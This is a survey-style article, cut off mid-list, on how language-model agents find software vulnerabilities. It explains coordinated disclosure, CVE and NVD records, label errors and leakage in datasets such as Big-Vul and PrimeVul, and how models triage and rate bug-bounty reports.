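# Autonomous vulnerability discovery with language models: training data, economics and disclosure

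## How software flaws are found, reported, recorded and fixed

Autonomous vulnerability discovery is the search for security flaws in software by AI systems that do most or all of the work themselves. These systems are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and code. According to *SoK*, a survey of the field by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), Google's system Big Sleep was reporting previously unknown flaws in real software as early as 2024. A vulnerability, or flaw for short, is a mistake in software that lets someone break its security, for example by reading private data or taking control of the machine. Bugs with no security impact should not be listed in the main public catalogue of flaws, under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026).

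Long before language models, people who looked for software flaws developed customs for who reports a flaw to whom, how long everyone keeps it secret and who writes the public entry. People still follow these customs when a model finds the flaw. An invented example shows most of them.

A hypothetical small open-source library opens picture files, and hundreds of other programs include it. Each file contains a number giving the length of the next piece of data. The library sets aside 64 bytes of memory for that piece, reads the number, and copies that many bytes in without checking whether the number is larger than 64. Ordinary pictures open without trouble, but a file with 65,535 in that position makes the library write far past the end of the space, over whatever the program keeps next to it in memory. An attacker who controls what is written there can sometimes take over the program. The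 repair is a single check that rejects the file if the number is larger than 64. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same flaw as its running example.

File parsers are a realistic place to look for flaws. Google's Project Zero research team lists the flaws it has reported to software makers in a public table, *Reporting Transparency*. On 3 November 2026, more than half of the reports still open concerned image codecs, the code that compresses and decompresses images.

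### Finding the flaw

The oldest method is manual audit. An expert reads the code and, wherever outside data comes in, asks what would happen if the sender were hostile. A good auditor looking at the right function would spot the missing check in minutes, but experts are scarce and a large program can have millions of lines, so most functions are never audited this way.

In static analysis, a program examines code without running it. The tool matches known bad patterns, or traces how data travels from the file to a risky operation such as the copy. It can scan the whole library quickly, but it raises many false alarms, often because it cannot tell that an earlier check has already made an operation safe. Its detection is also uneven. Nong and colleagues cite tests in which detectors caught anywhere from none to all of the known flaws, depending on the type of flaw.

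Fuzzing means feeding a program many altered inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer for the picture library would start from a few valid files, change bytes mostly at random, and try millions of variants. Eventually one would have an oversized length number and crash the library. Unlike a static warning, the crash comes with a file that reproduces it. But a fuzzer finds only flaws that its inputs reach and that make the program fail visibly. If the library verified a checksum before reading the length, it would reject nearly every altered file before reaching the copy. A fuzzer can also miss a flaw that leaks data without causing a crash.

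Many of the candidate flaws that fuzzers and static analysers report are false positives, as Lbath and colleagues note, so human experts still had to sort the candidates, prove which were real and fix those.

### Proof, private report and embargo

Suppose that a researcher with no connection to the project finds the missing check by reading the code. The flaw is at this point a zero-day, a vulnerability not yet known to those who could fix it. (An attacker may have got there earlier. Lbath and colleagues cite a measurement in which attacks using zero-days went on for 312 days, on average, before disclosure.)

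A suspicion alone is of little use to a busy programmer, so the researcher prepares a proof of vulnerability, which is an input or procedure showing that the reported flaw is real. Here it would be a picture file with the oversized number, along with a log of the memory error it causes. An exploit is input or code that uses a vulnerability, for instance to run the attacker's own commands. A working exploit proves the flaw, but a flaw can be proved with much less. Nong and colleagues point out that proofs are hard to produce and easy to check. Whoever receives this one can open the file and see whether the library crashes.

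On 1 March the researcher sends the proof privately to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the library's code. If the flaw had been in a company's product, the report might have gone through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. Many companies run theirs on a platform such as HackerOne, which receives the reports, may do a first round of sorting, and passes on the payment.

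Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or a set period. The period of secrecy is called the embargo. By custom it usually lasts 90 days, which in this case would end on 30 May. The CVE Program lists an embargo among the usual elements of a disclosure policy but prescribes no policy, and the length varies between finders. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days. Project Zero follows a policy that Willis (2025), writing for the team, calls 90+30. The vendor has 90 days to produce a fix, and if it meets the deadline, the team withholds the details for 30 more days so that users can install the fix. Since July 2025 the team has also publicly named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving the details.

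The time to fix a flaw varies widely. In the Project Zero table, the maintainers of FreeType, a font library, fixed one flaw on the day they heard of it, while Imagination, which designs graphics chips, needed 101 days for another. By early November, six reports had passed their deadline without a fix, four of them about Google's own Pixel phones. The longest series of data comes from the Zero Day Initiative. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to release, among fixed cases, was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. A flaw that goes through that programme therefore typically stays secret for three to four months. This wait makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, and automated discovery now makes that harder to assume.

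### Triage, fix and release

The maintainer first triages the report, deciding whether it is valid, new and serious. This is quick for the picture library because the file crashes it on the first try. A report without a proof can take hours to triage, and the maintainer of a small project may be a volunteer.

The maintainer then fixes the flaw. Writing the comparison takes a minute, but the maintainer should also look for the same mistake elsewhere in the library and check that legitimate pictures still open. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

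On 10 April the maintainer adds the change, called a fix commit, to the library's public code, and on 14 April releases a new version. The flaw is now an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability that usually has a fix available. It may have become one on 10 April, because anyone who read the commit could see the new length check and work out what had been missing.

### The public record

Alongside the release, the maintainer arranges a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public entry that gives one disclosed vulnerability a unique identifier. The CVE Program authorises many issuers, including software companies, open-source projects, researchers and bounty providers. The issuer whose remit fits best, usually the product's supplier, has the first chance to assign the identifier. A small project that is not an issuer can request an identifier from one that covers it, such as GitHub,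 which hosts much open-source code.

Once an issuer has made an identifier public, it must publish the record within 72 hours, and the program recommends doing so within 24. The record must name at least one affected or possibly affected product, describe the flaw in prose, link to a public source of information, and give the flaw's type or cause. For the type, the program recommends using CWE, a standard list of software weaknesses. The picture library's flaw is number 787 on that list, an out-of-bounds write. All software that includes the library shares one identifier because it shares the faulty code. An issuer may assign a new identifier if the fix turns out to be incomplete. The rules do not require the record to include the faulty code, the fix or a proof, although the link often leads to them.

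The CVE record then passes to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds a severity score and other details. The scores follow CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. A flaw that lets an attacker run code when a victim opens a file commonly scores between 7 and 9. The NVD's staff used to aim to add these details to every record. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the database, dropped that goal on 15 April 2026, citing a surge in submissions. The NVD still lists every record but adds details only to those that meet its priority criteria, so a flaw in an obscure picture library might wait indefinitely for them. The NVD also no longer routinely provides its own score where the issuer has supplied one.

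### Installation and attack

A fix protects users only after they install it. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. For a shared library, the makers of programs that include it must first put the new version into their products, and then system operators, the people who run the computers, must install those updates. Lbath and colleagues report that in companies, a patch for software on users' machines can take more than six months to reach 90% of those machines.

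Attackers can use that time, because they can learn from the fix where the flaw was, and every machine without the update still has it. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA has reliable evidence that someone has exploited a vulnerability, it adds the CVE identifier to its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV). It recommends that every organisation use the list in deciding what to patch first. Flaws tend to be listed early or not at all. Lbath and colleagues found that, among the flaws CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in each year from 2022 to 2026. Roughly a quarter were on the list by the day the record appeared, so operators had no head start on those.

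A high CVSS score does not necessarily mean a real danger of attack, and US policy now reflects the difference. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a June 2026 directive tells federal agencies to prioritise fixes by real-world risk. CISA (2026) lists four factors: whether the vulnerable system is exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and how much a successful attack would yield. Agencies have three days to install fixes for the most urgent flaws, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. The flaw in the picture library could rank high if the library runs on a public website that accepts uploads, but could probably wait if the library runs on an isolated back-office machine.

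### What a language-model agent adds

An agent is a language model that plans steps, uses tools and acts on the results. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, context and checks. Given the picture library, an agent reads the parser much as an auditor would and suspects that it takes the length from the file without comparing it with 64. The agent then builds a test file and runs the library on it. If the library crashes, the agent drafts a report and attaches the file. Otherwise, it revises or drops its guess.

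None of those steps is new, but one system can now do them all in sequence, without an expert carrying the results from one tool to the next, and can repeat the process on as much code as someone will pay for. Lbath and colleagues call a system an agent only if it plans and runs the task itself. In 2024, language models mostly performed single steps within procedures that people had designed, such as writing the small program that connects a fuzzer to a library.

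Precision and recall measure how well such a system does. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that are reported. Suppose the library contains ten flaws. An agent that files eight reports, six of them correct, has a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%. Another agent that files a hundred reports, nine of them correct, has a precision of 9% and a recall of 90%. The second agent finds more flaws, but the maintainer has to rule out 91 false reports, and a volunteer may well stop reading before reaching the real ones. Nobody knows the total number of flaws in real software, so researchers can measure recall only on test programs whose flaws they already know. For that reason, Lbath and colleagues grade systems by precision.

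Developers can try to raise precision or recall by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. A model that has already learned from billions of lines of code might train on another 5,000 examples, each showing a function before and after its repair. The picture library would supply one example, because its fix commit contains the old and new code and its CVE record labels the type of mistake. Fine-tuning can also raise one measure and lower the other. If the first agent found eight of the ten flaws after fine-tuning but filed forty reports, its recall would have risen to 80% and its precision would have fallen to 20%. Whether that is an improvement depends largely on who has to read the reports.

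We cannot tell from the invented flaw how much a model learns from such public records, or how often agents find flaws in real software that auditors and fuzzers have missed. It is also unclear whether repair can keep pace, now that the number of published CVE records has more than doubled in a year. Attackers can run agents too, so a fix that takes months to reach users may give them more opportunity than it once did. If a second finder may be only days behind the first, there is also the question of what the first should publish and when.

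## What the public CVE record offers as training data

The public CVE list held 359,627 records on 22 June 2026, according to *PoCEvolve* (2026), a study of how to produce proofs of vulnerability from published fixes. A model can learn from these records what types of flaws exist and how experts describe them. But issuers write the records for people who have to decide whether to install an update and don't need the code for that. To learn what a flaw looks like inside a program, a model needs the fix commit, which researchers have to track down and interpret.

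### What a record contains

The CVE Program's format reserves one part of each record for the issuer and allows further parts in which other organisations can add information. With the NVD's additions, the record for the invented picture library might look like this:

| Field | Usual source | Entry for the picture library | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and date | Issuer | A CVE number, 14 April | Linking sources, sorting by time |
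| Product and versions | Issuer | The library, every version before the April release | Finding the old code |
| Description | Issuer | A crafted picture file causes an out-of-bounds write | Learning how people describe flaws |
| Weakness type | Issuer or NVD | CWE-787 | Learning to classify flaws |
| Severity | Issuer or NVD | 7.8 out of 10, with the eight ratings behind the score | Learning to rank flaws |
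| References | Issuer | Release notes, perhaps the fix commit | Getting to the code |

A CVE record doesn't contain the flawed code, the fix or a proof of concept, so its value as training data depends on links to them. When developers fix a flaw in open-source software, the record should gain a link to the commit, as Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen (2021) describe in *CVEfixes*. In practice, most records have no such link. *PoCEvolve* reports that 31,935 records, or about 9%, link to a patch on GitHub. Some of the other fixes are on other sites, and many are for commercial products whose code is not public. A model trained on linked fixes therefore learns mainly about open-source software on GitHub.

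The link also gives little indication of when people knew of the flaw. In the 26,803 cases where the patch was still available, 97.1% of the fixes were older than the CVE record, by a median of 18 days and a mean of 147. The commit date is therefore the better date for sorting training examples by age.

### From a record to a labelled function

Bhandari and colleagues built CVEfixes, a tool that downloads the NVD's data, discards every record without a link to a fix, copies the linked projects and extracts the old and new versions of the changed files and functions. The first release of the resulting dataset, also called CVEfixes, covered 5,365 records from 1,754 projects.

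A detector also needs labels. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu et al., 2024) describes the usual rule. If a security fix changed a function, the old version is labeled vulnerable and the new version safe. Functions that the fix did not change are also labeled safe. Because no expert has to review the code, the rule can produce hundreds of thousands of examples.

Labelling every function that a fix changes as vulnerable works well if the commit only adds one comparison to one function. But if the maintainer also makes that function return an error, changes three others to handle it, and tidies the indentation of a fifth, the rule labels five functions vulnerable when four were harmless. *MONO* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a real example, the fix for CVE-2018-5269, in which one change matters to security and the rest replace one kind of internal check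 with another. That commit accounts for 15 labels in the MegaVul dataset, and 14 of them are wrong.

The "safe" labels are also doubtful, because they only mean that nobody had yet reported a flaw in the function. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) reports identical functions with opposite labels. These functions were labeled safe when an earlier commit left them untouched, then vulnerable once developers discovered the flaw. Such contradictions are rare in the data, but they reveal only the flaws that someone eventually found.

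Four datasets made this approach standard. Devign (2019) searched four large C projects for commits with security-related keywords, and four security researchers spent 600 hours checking the results. Big-Vul (2020), which covers 348 C and C++ projects, and CVEfixes (2021) both start from CVE records. PatchDB (2021) combines fixes linked from the NVD with others from outside it. It found that only about a quarter of even the promising candidates were security fixes, and it generated artificial variants to get more examples.

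These collections are old but still in use. Sultana, Afreen and Eisty (2026), in *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis*, fine-tuned models on Big-Vul, which has 11,823 vulnerable entries and 253,096 others. They dropped most of the safe functions to balance the two classes. Balancing can help a model learn, but a balanced test overstates how precise the model would be on code where most functions are safe. A detector that catches 90% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would have a precision of 90% on equal numbers of each, but only 21% with 33 safe functions for every flawed one.

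### How many labels are wrong

Ding and colleagues had three people check 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several datasets. Only 24% of Devign's labels were correct, despite the 600 hours spent on them. For automatically labelled datasets, Ding and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found 25% of labels correct in Big-Vul, 52% in CVEfixes and 60% in DiverseVul, a newer collection. Experts labelled SVEN by hand, and 94% of its labels were correct, but it has only about 800 vulnerable functions.

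Croft and colleagues found much higher label accuracy in the same datasets, 80% for Devign and 54% for Big-Vul. They read 70 functions per dataset, and samples of 50 and 70 are too large for chance to explain a gap between 24% and 80%. The two teams used different tests. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed lines were related to the reported flaw, and they counted unclear cases as correct. Ding and colleagues required the function itself to be vulnerable, and they also judged that many of Devign's commits did not fix a security flaw. The stricter test seems better for training a model to identify the faulty function.

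Commits that touch several functions cause only some of the wrong labels. In Big-Vul, Croft and colleagues attributed 28% of the wrong labels to supporting changes, such as the new error handling in the picture library, and 25% to unrelated changes. The remaining 47% came from tracing a flaw to the wrong commit, mostly with Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, because its developers do not work on GitHub.

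Even with better tracing and stricter labels, some real flaws could not be reliably recognised from the code supplied. Gao and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of the CVE records in MegaVul have such "undecidable" patches. One example is CVE-2022-20500, where the fix catches an error that could otherwise make a device restart repeatedly. The old code follows normal practice for its language and is dangerous because of how the rest of the system reacts. A model trained on the old function alone cannot learn the flaw from it and may learn some irrelevant feature instead. The estimate depends partly on what a language model could work out in 2025, and a better model with access to more of the system might well decide some of these cases.

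### The evidence ladder

A wrong label is possible because a label is only somebody's claim. Nong and colleagues arrange vulnerability data by how much it proves, in what they call an evidence ladder. Their example has the same missing length check as the picture library: a function named `parse_record` uses the standard C function `memcpy` to copy `len` bytes, whatever the input gives as `len`. The flaw can appear in a dataset in any of these forms, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

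| Form | In the `memcpy` example | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | CWE-787, a severity score, a file and line | Someone assigned a category | Everything about the code itself |
| Labelled code | `parse_record`, marked vulnerable | Someone considers the function vulnerable | Which line, why, and whether the label is right |
| Patch | Two lines that add a length check before the copy | A developer with authority over the code changed it to remove the flaw | Whether every changed line matters to security |
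| Running proof | An input in which `len` is 65,535 | The program really does misbehave in the tested setup | Whether other inputs reach the flaw by another route |

Written explanations and execution logs fall outside this ranking. Even a detailed explanation can be wrong, and a crash log exists only if someone already has an input that causes the crash.

A CVE record itself contains only metadata, though a good link in it can lead to a patch. Working proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs) are much scarcer. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 470,921 public PoC reports from 13 platforms with all 234,982 CVE records up to July 2024 and found no public PoC for 78.9% of the records. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because they matched by CVE number and only 18.5% of the reports included one. The PoCs that are public often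 don't work as published. Eight participants tried to reproduce 150 flaws from the reports and succeeded directly with 28%. They reached 78.7% after combining several sources and using a language model to help fill gaps and diagnose errors.

Nong and colleagues collected 1,522 papers on vulnerability data and coded 111 of them in depth to compare datasets on this ladder. Of the 111, 93 contribute a dataset. A language model drafted each entry, the authors checked it, and every positive grade required a supporting verbatim quotation from the paper. They chose the 111 papers for their influence or rarity, so the proportions describe prominent datasets and may not hold for the whole field.

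Of the 24 datasets of running proofs, tests and exploits, 15 both contain real-world flaws and have independently checked labels. Of the 41 datasets of code samples, 20 draw on real projects or CVE records, but only 3 keep the code in the unit in which people deploy it, and only 2 do both. Without the surrounding code, a function can look vulnerable when it isn't. If another part of the picture library had already rejected large lengths, the copying function would look just as dangerous on its own, but no file could exploit it. Nong and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between the two kinds of dataset is partly a matter of definition, because any proof that runs counts as a checked label.

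Researchers nevertheless train models on the weaker material. They used 25 of the 41 code-sample datasets for training and kept all 24 executable ones for testing. Much of the reason is the effort needed to build executable examples. One team that Nong and colleagues cite went through about 2,500 sources and 448 CVE records and got 23 working exploits, far too few to train a detector. The same number of records would yield hundreds of labelled functions in an afternoon.

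### Duplicates, time leakage and contamination

Bad labels make a model worse. Leakage, in which information about the test examples reaches the model during training, inflates its test scores.

The simplest form of overlap between training and test data is duplication. Programmers copy code, and a dataset may include several versions of the same project. Ding and colleagues found that 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in the CVEfixes test data were exact copies of training examples, as were 12.7% in Big-Vul. Near-duplicates are more common, and Nong and colleagues cite a study that found up to 68% near-duplication between training and test data. Suppose a detector can find 40% of the flaws that are new to it and has memorized its training data. If 19 of 100 flawed test functions are copies, it finds those 19 plus 40% of the other 81, for a score of 51%. With 68 copies it would score 81%,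 even though it would be no better at finding new flaws.

The effect of duplicates varies by dataset, though. When Croft and colleagues removed them from the test data, a model's overall score did not change on Big-Vul, but it fell by 14% on Devign and by 82% on D2A. D2A's labels come from a static analyser, and its average function had 57 duplicates.

Time leakage means training a model on data from later than the data used to test it. If a maintainer finds that ten similar functions lack the same length check and repairs all ten in one commit, a random split that assigns 80% of the data to training will put about eight of them there and perhaps one in the test set. The model will then have seen eight repaired examples of the mistake it is supposed to discover. In real use, it would have had to find the first one before anyone knew about the other nine. The remedy is to train on older commits,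 test on newer ones and never divide a commit between the two.

Even a careful split doesn't help if the test data was already in the model's pretraining data, a problem called contamination. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a large language model learns from huge collections of public text and code. Those collections probably include many CVE records, fix commits and articles about well-known flaws. Suppose a test uses 100 published flaws, and the model memorized 30 of them in pretraining. If it can solve one in five of the other 70, it scores 44%, but it would score 20% on flaws published after its training ended. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly because developers seldom disclose their training data. Test designers can instead use recent flaws or private code, or rewrite known examples so that memorization helps less.

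Few datasets take such precautions. Nong and colleagues found that 49 of the 90 datasets where leakage is relevant do not address it. Another five use a random split without removing duplicates, which doesn't prevent leakage. Only five guard against contamination, and four of those consist of running proofs. Labelling data correctly takes hundreds of hours of expert work, but splitting it by date requires little more than the dates, so effort is a poor excuse for not addressing leakage.

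### What happened when researchers cleaned the data

Ding and colleagues tested how much these problems mattered by building a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul. They merged Big-Vul, CVEfixes and two similar collections, left out Devign because so many of its commits were unrelated to security, and removed duplicates. They then labelled the pre-commit version of a function as vulnerable only if it met one of two rules: the commit changed no other function, or the NVD's description named the function, or named its file when the commit changed no other function there. In samples, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones, with the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing.

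Ding and colleagues measured models by F1, which combines precision and recall into a single number that is low if either is low. The two invented agents of the previous section would score 67% (precision 75%, recall 60%) and 16% (precision 9%, recall 90%). StarCoder2, an open-weight code model with 7 billion parameters, scored 68.26% when they trained and tested it on Big-Vul, but 3.09% on PrimeVul.

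That often-quoted pair of numbers exaggerates the effect of cleaning the test, because the model that scored 3.09% had still been trained on Big-Vul. After training on PrimeVul, it reached 18.05%. The fairer comparison is therefore between 68% and 18%, still a very large drop. Some of that drop occurs because vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers precision regardless of data quality. The labels, the duplicates and the split by date also changed together, so their separate effects can't be determined from these scores.

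Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, would have hidden the problem. StarCoder2's accuracy on PrimeVul was 97.02%, slightly below the 97.3% that a program would have scored by calling every function safe. Ding and colleagues therefore also tested each model on pairs of functions, one flawed and the other its repaired version, which usually differ by a few lines. StarCoder2 judged both correctly in 2.3% of pairs and called both safe in 88.3%. GPT-4 did no better than random guessing on the pairs, even when it reasoned step by step. Both models are long out of date, and they saw only isolated functions and could not run any code, so the result is weak evidence of what current agents can do. It does show that the older datasets had led researchers to badly overestimate their progress.

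PrimeVul's strict rules often exclude flaws that developers could repair only by changing several functions at once, which may be harder to find. Its cleaner labels also don't restore the missing surrounding code. When Gao and colleagues had agents look for the causes of flaws in MegaVul, 89% of the patches required more than one additional piece of code from elsewhere in the project.

### Severity and weakness labels after April 2026

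Some models are trained on the record itself, for example to predict a flaw's severity or CWE type from its description. The NVD's analysts were the main source of labels for these models, so the change of 15 April 2026 matters to the people who train them as well as to those who install patches.

NIST announced the change after its staff had added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) reports that NIST now prioritises flaws in the KEV catalogue, in software that the US federal government uses, and in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical. Anyone can request details on other records by email. NIST also moved every unprocessed record from before March 2026, a backlog that had been building since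 early 2024, into a "Not Scheduled" category.

Records from older years remain fairly usable. In the October 2026 copy of the NVD that Dixit and colleagues used, 94.4% of the valid records from 2024 had a description, a score and a specific weakness type. Missing labels in newer records are a problem mainly because they are not missing at random. The records that the NVD's analysts still process include many flaws in widely used or already attacked software and few in obscure image libraries, so a model trained only on them could easily learn to overestimate how dangerous a typical flaw is.

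Training on the issuers' own labels avoids that gap but introduces another inconsistency. The NVD used to provide a fairly uniform set of its own scores, often alongside the issuer's. Now the issuer's score may be the only one, and different organisations can score the same flaw differently. A shift in average severity between 2025 and 2027 may therefore partly reflect a change in who assigns the scores. CWE categories also overlap, so two competent issuers can assign different weakness types to the same flaw. Labels may also become outdated, since NIST now reanalyses a changed record only if it knows that the change materially affects the details it added.

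Researchers can limit the damage by recording who assigned each label and by working from a fixed copy of the database, as Dixit and colleagues did. Using a model to fill in the missing labels can introduce errors. Dixit and colleagues' fine-tuned model chose the right severity level for about 70% of the 2024 records, but it gave 20% of them a score of 9.8, the most common critical score, when the true share was 10.5%. Training another model on those predictions would pass on the exaggeration. The change affects fix-commit labelling less, because the issuers supply the descriptions and most of the links.

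## Bug-bounty reports as training data, and the dispute over their use

A bug-bounty report contains much of what a CVE record leaves out. For the picture library, the researcher would explain how a crafted file reaches the unchecked copy, list the steps to reproduce the crash, attach the file, and describe what an attacker could do with it. The company's reviewers would then ask questions, perhaps argue about the severity, and close the report with a verdict. The CVE record contains only a sentence or two and some ratings.

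Researchers and companies can choose to make their reports on HackerOne public. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 of these disclosed reports from 316 programmes. The reports include dates, reviewers' comments, status changes, the weakness type, the severity and the researcher's reputation score on the platform, and some also show the payment. HackerOne paid $25,000 for a report of a critical information leak in its own service, according to its *We’re Running Hai Insight Agent on Our Own Bug Bounty Program*.

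Bug-bounty reports are unusual as training data because they come with verdicts. Unlike a "safe" function in a fix-commit dataset, a rejected report contains someone's argument that a flaw exists, often followed by a reviewer's reason for disagreeing. A model could learn from it why a plausible suspicion was wrong, which is the most important thing for a low-precision detector to learn.

A reviewer's verdict on a report depends on the programme's rules as well as on the software. Reviewers mark a report "Resolved" when they have fixed a real flaw, "Informative" when it is useful but needs no action, and "Not Applicable" or "Spam" when it is neither. Zheng and colleagues describe a report of a website that revealed an internal file path. The problem was real, but the reviewer marked the report "Informative" because the site was outside the programme's scope. A model trained on that verdict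 could wrongly learn that the problem did not exist.

### Which reports become public

Most reports stay private. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, according to its *Agents vs. agents*. That is about a seventh of the number Zheng and colleagues could collect from all 316 programmes over several years.

The public reports are also unrepresentative. Reviewers had accepted 8,542 of the 9,942, or 86%. Across the whole platform, HackerOne (2026) confirmed only about 25% of findings as exploitable. A programme can accept a report without confirming an exploit, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Companies have little reason to publish reports they dismissed, and researchers may prefer not to advertise them.

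Records of failed attempts are even scarcer. A researcher who spends a weekend on the picture library's parser and finds nothing has nothing to submit. Even a successful report usually describes only the route that worked, so a model trained on such reports gets little data about the search itself. Companies that run their own agents can collect this data. HackerOne's testing agents log their failed attempts, according to HackerOne's *H1 Continuous Testing*, although the stated purpose is to show customers and auditors what the agents tested.

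The disclosed reports mostly cover different flaws from those in the fix-commit datasets, many of which consist of C and C++ code. Information disclosure is the largest single type, at 9.4%. The variants of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser, together make up 13.8%. Memory errors like the picture library's are not among the ten most common types. A model trained on these reports would learn mainly about flaws in websites and online services.

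### Predicting the reviewers' verdict

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models could tell valid reports from invalid ones, counting "Informative" reports as invalid. They randomly assigned 7,953 reports to training and 1,989 to testing, with the same proportion of invalid reports in each set. They gave the reports to GPT-5 and DeepSeek without examples, and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, on the training set.

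| Method | Accuracy | Recall on valid reports | Recall on invalid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.822 | 0.912 | 0.275 |
| DeepSeek | 0.789 | 0.846 | 0.439 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.881 | 0.956 | 0.425 |
| Accepting every report | 0.859 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is calculated from the share of valid reports. Since 8,542 of the 9,942 reports were valid, a program that accepted everything would be right 86% of the time. GPT-5 and DeepSeek were less accurate than that, and RoBERTa was only two percentage points more accurate. GPT-5 caught about 77 of the roughly 280 invalid reports in the test. It also rejected about 150 valid ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections were mistakes.

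These models would perform even worse on a realistic mix of reports. If 25 of 100 reports were valid, and GPT-5 recognised valid and invalid reports as often as it did in the test, it would accept about 23 of the valid reports and 54 of the 75 invalid ones. Its accuracy would fall to 43%, and seven in ten of the reports it accepted would be invalid. Rejecting every report would be 75% accurate, although no programme could use such a rule.

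RoBERTa's result suggests that past verdicts are useful training data, because this small model, trained on fewer than 8,000 reports, beat GPT-5 on every measure in the table. Its lead may be somewhat overstated, because bounty platforms receive many near-duplicate reports and the random split may have put some of them in both the training and test sets. GPT-5's scores may be inflated too, if its pretraining data included some of these public reports. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its scores are a poor guide to current models.

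Some of the errors came from missing information. A few reports relied on screenshots or videos that the models had no access to, and the models were not given the reasons programmes reject reports. Zheng and colleagues therefore drew up 15 categories of rejected report, from false alarms and duplicates to real problems with too little impact. They tested these only on information-disclosure reports. For each new report, a search program gave GPT-5 up to three very similar past reports, along with the reason for any rejection. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, adds text to the model's input without changing the model.

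With past reports, GPT-5's recall on invalid reports rose from 0.293 to 0.856, and its recall on valid ones improved slightly. Its accuracy rose from 0.781 to 0.885, compared with about 0.84 for accepting every report, judging by the published results. Lists of the websites each programme covered lowered accuracy, from 0.781 to 0.699 on their own and from 0.885 to 0.803 when added to the past reports.

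The improvement is large, but the search may sometimes have come close to supplying the answer, because it accepted only past reports that described essentially the same issue. In the example that Zheng and colleagues examine, the search found the same report that the new one cited. Looking up how reviewers handled the same complaint last time is a good way to triage, but it probably helps much less with a flaw unlike any previously reported to the programme.

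Elastic has access to more of its own rejected reports than any outsider does. It calibrated a triage agent against 3,300 real reports, and the agent matched human decisions 85% of the time. Like GPT-5's accuracy, that figure needs to be compared with the result of rejecting every report. If three in four of the reports were invalid, an agent that did so would have matched 75% of the decisions.

The human verdicts may be biased toward researchers with high reputations. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The researcher with the higher reputation had the better outcome in 155 pairs (60%) and the worse outcome in 25%. In the remaining pairs, the two researchers had equal reputation scores. Zheng and colleagues also found that, among reports RoBERTa had rejected, reviewers had accepted 59% of those from researchers with high reputations and 31%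 of those from researchers with low reputations.

Zheng and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that reviewers are more lenient towards researchers they trust. Another explanation is that researchers with high reputation scores write better reports, since HackerOne adds 7 points for a resolved report and deducts 5 or 10 for a bad one. They may also choose their targets better. In one pair, both researchers reported that an attacker could trick visitors into clicking on a hidden page. The researcher with 8,342 points reported this in a Palo Alto Software web application. The one with 44 points reported it on the Kubernetes website, where the reviewer saw no sensitive action for an attacker to trigger, so both reviewers could have been right. Still, anyone who trains a model on verdicts should probably keep the researcher's name and score out of the input.

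### How a report's wording affects severity ratings

Researchers usually earn more for more severe flaws, so they have a reason to describe the worst case in their reports. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) studied how models rate severity from these reports. They collected 4,281 disclosed reports from HackerOne and from Huntr, a platform that covers open-source projects. For 240 of the Huntr reports, they compared the models' scores with the CVSS rating the researcher and the vendor had agreed on.

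Eight models chose among the five severity levels, with several styles of prompt. GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model did best, both reaching 49.58% correct. Answering "Medium" every time would have scored 39.17%. Fine-tuning on the remaining reports raised the score of Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 37.08% to 56.25% with the same basic prompt. Feng and colleagues call this result an optimistic upper bound because they chose the training settings using the same 240 reports they tested on.

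Most errors overstated severity. Between 45% and 91% of the scores were too high, depending on the model and prompt. The models were especially bad at recognising minor flaws. When the prompt included an example, none of them correctly identified more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. A triage tool that inflates the severity of minor flaws fills the top of the list with them, whereas urgent reports still tend to end up near the top if the errors are random.

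Feng and colleagues read the models' explanations for four reports in detail and found three recurring mistakes:

- **Treating a possible consequence as a demonstrated one.** One report showed that an attacker could overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker could then install tools to take over the server. The agreed rating was no loss of confidentiality, since the flaw itself revealed no data. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss as high.
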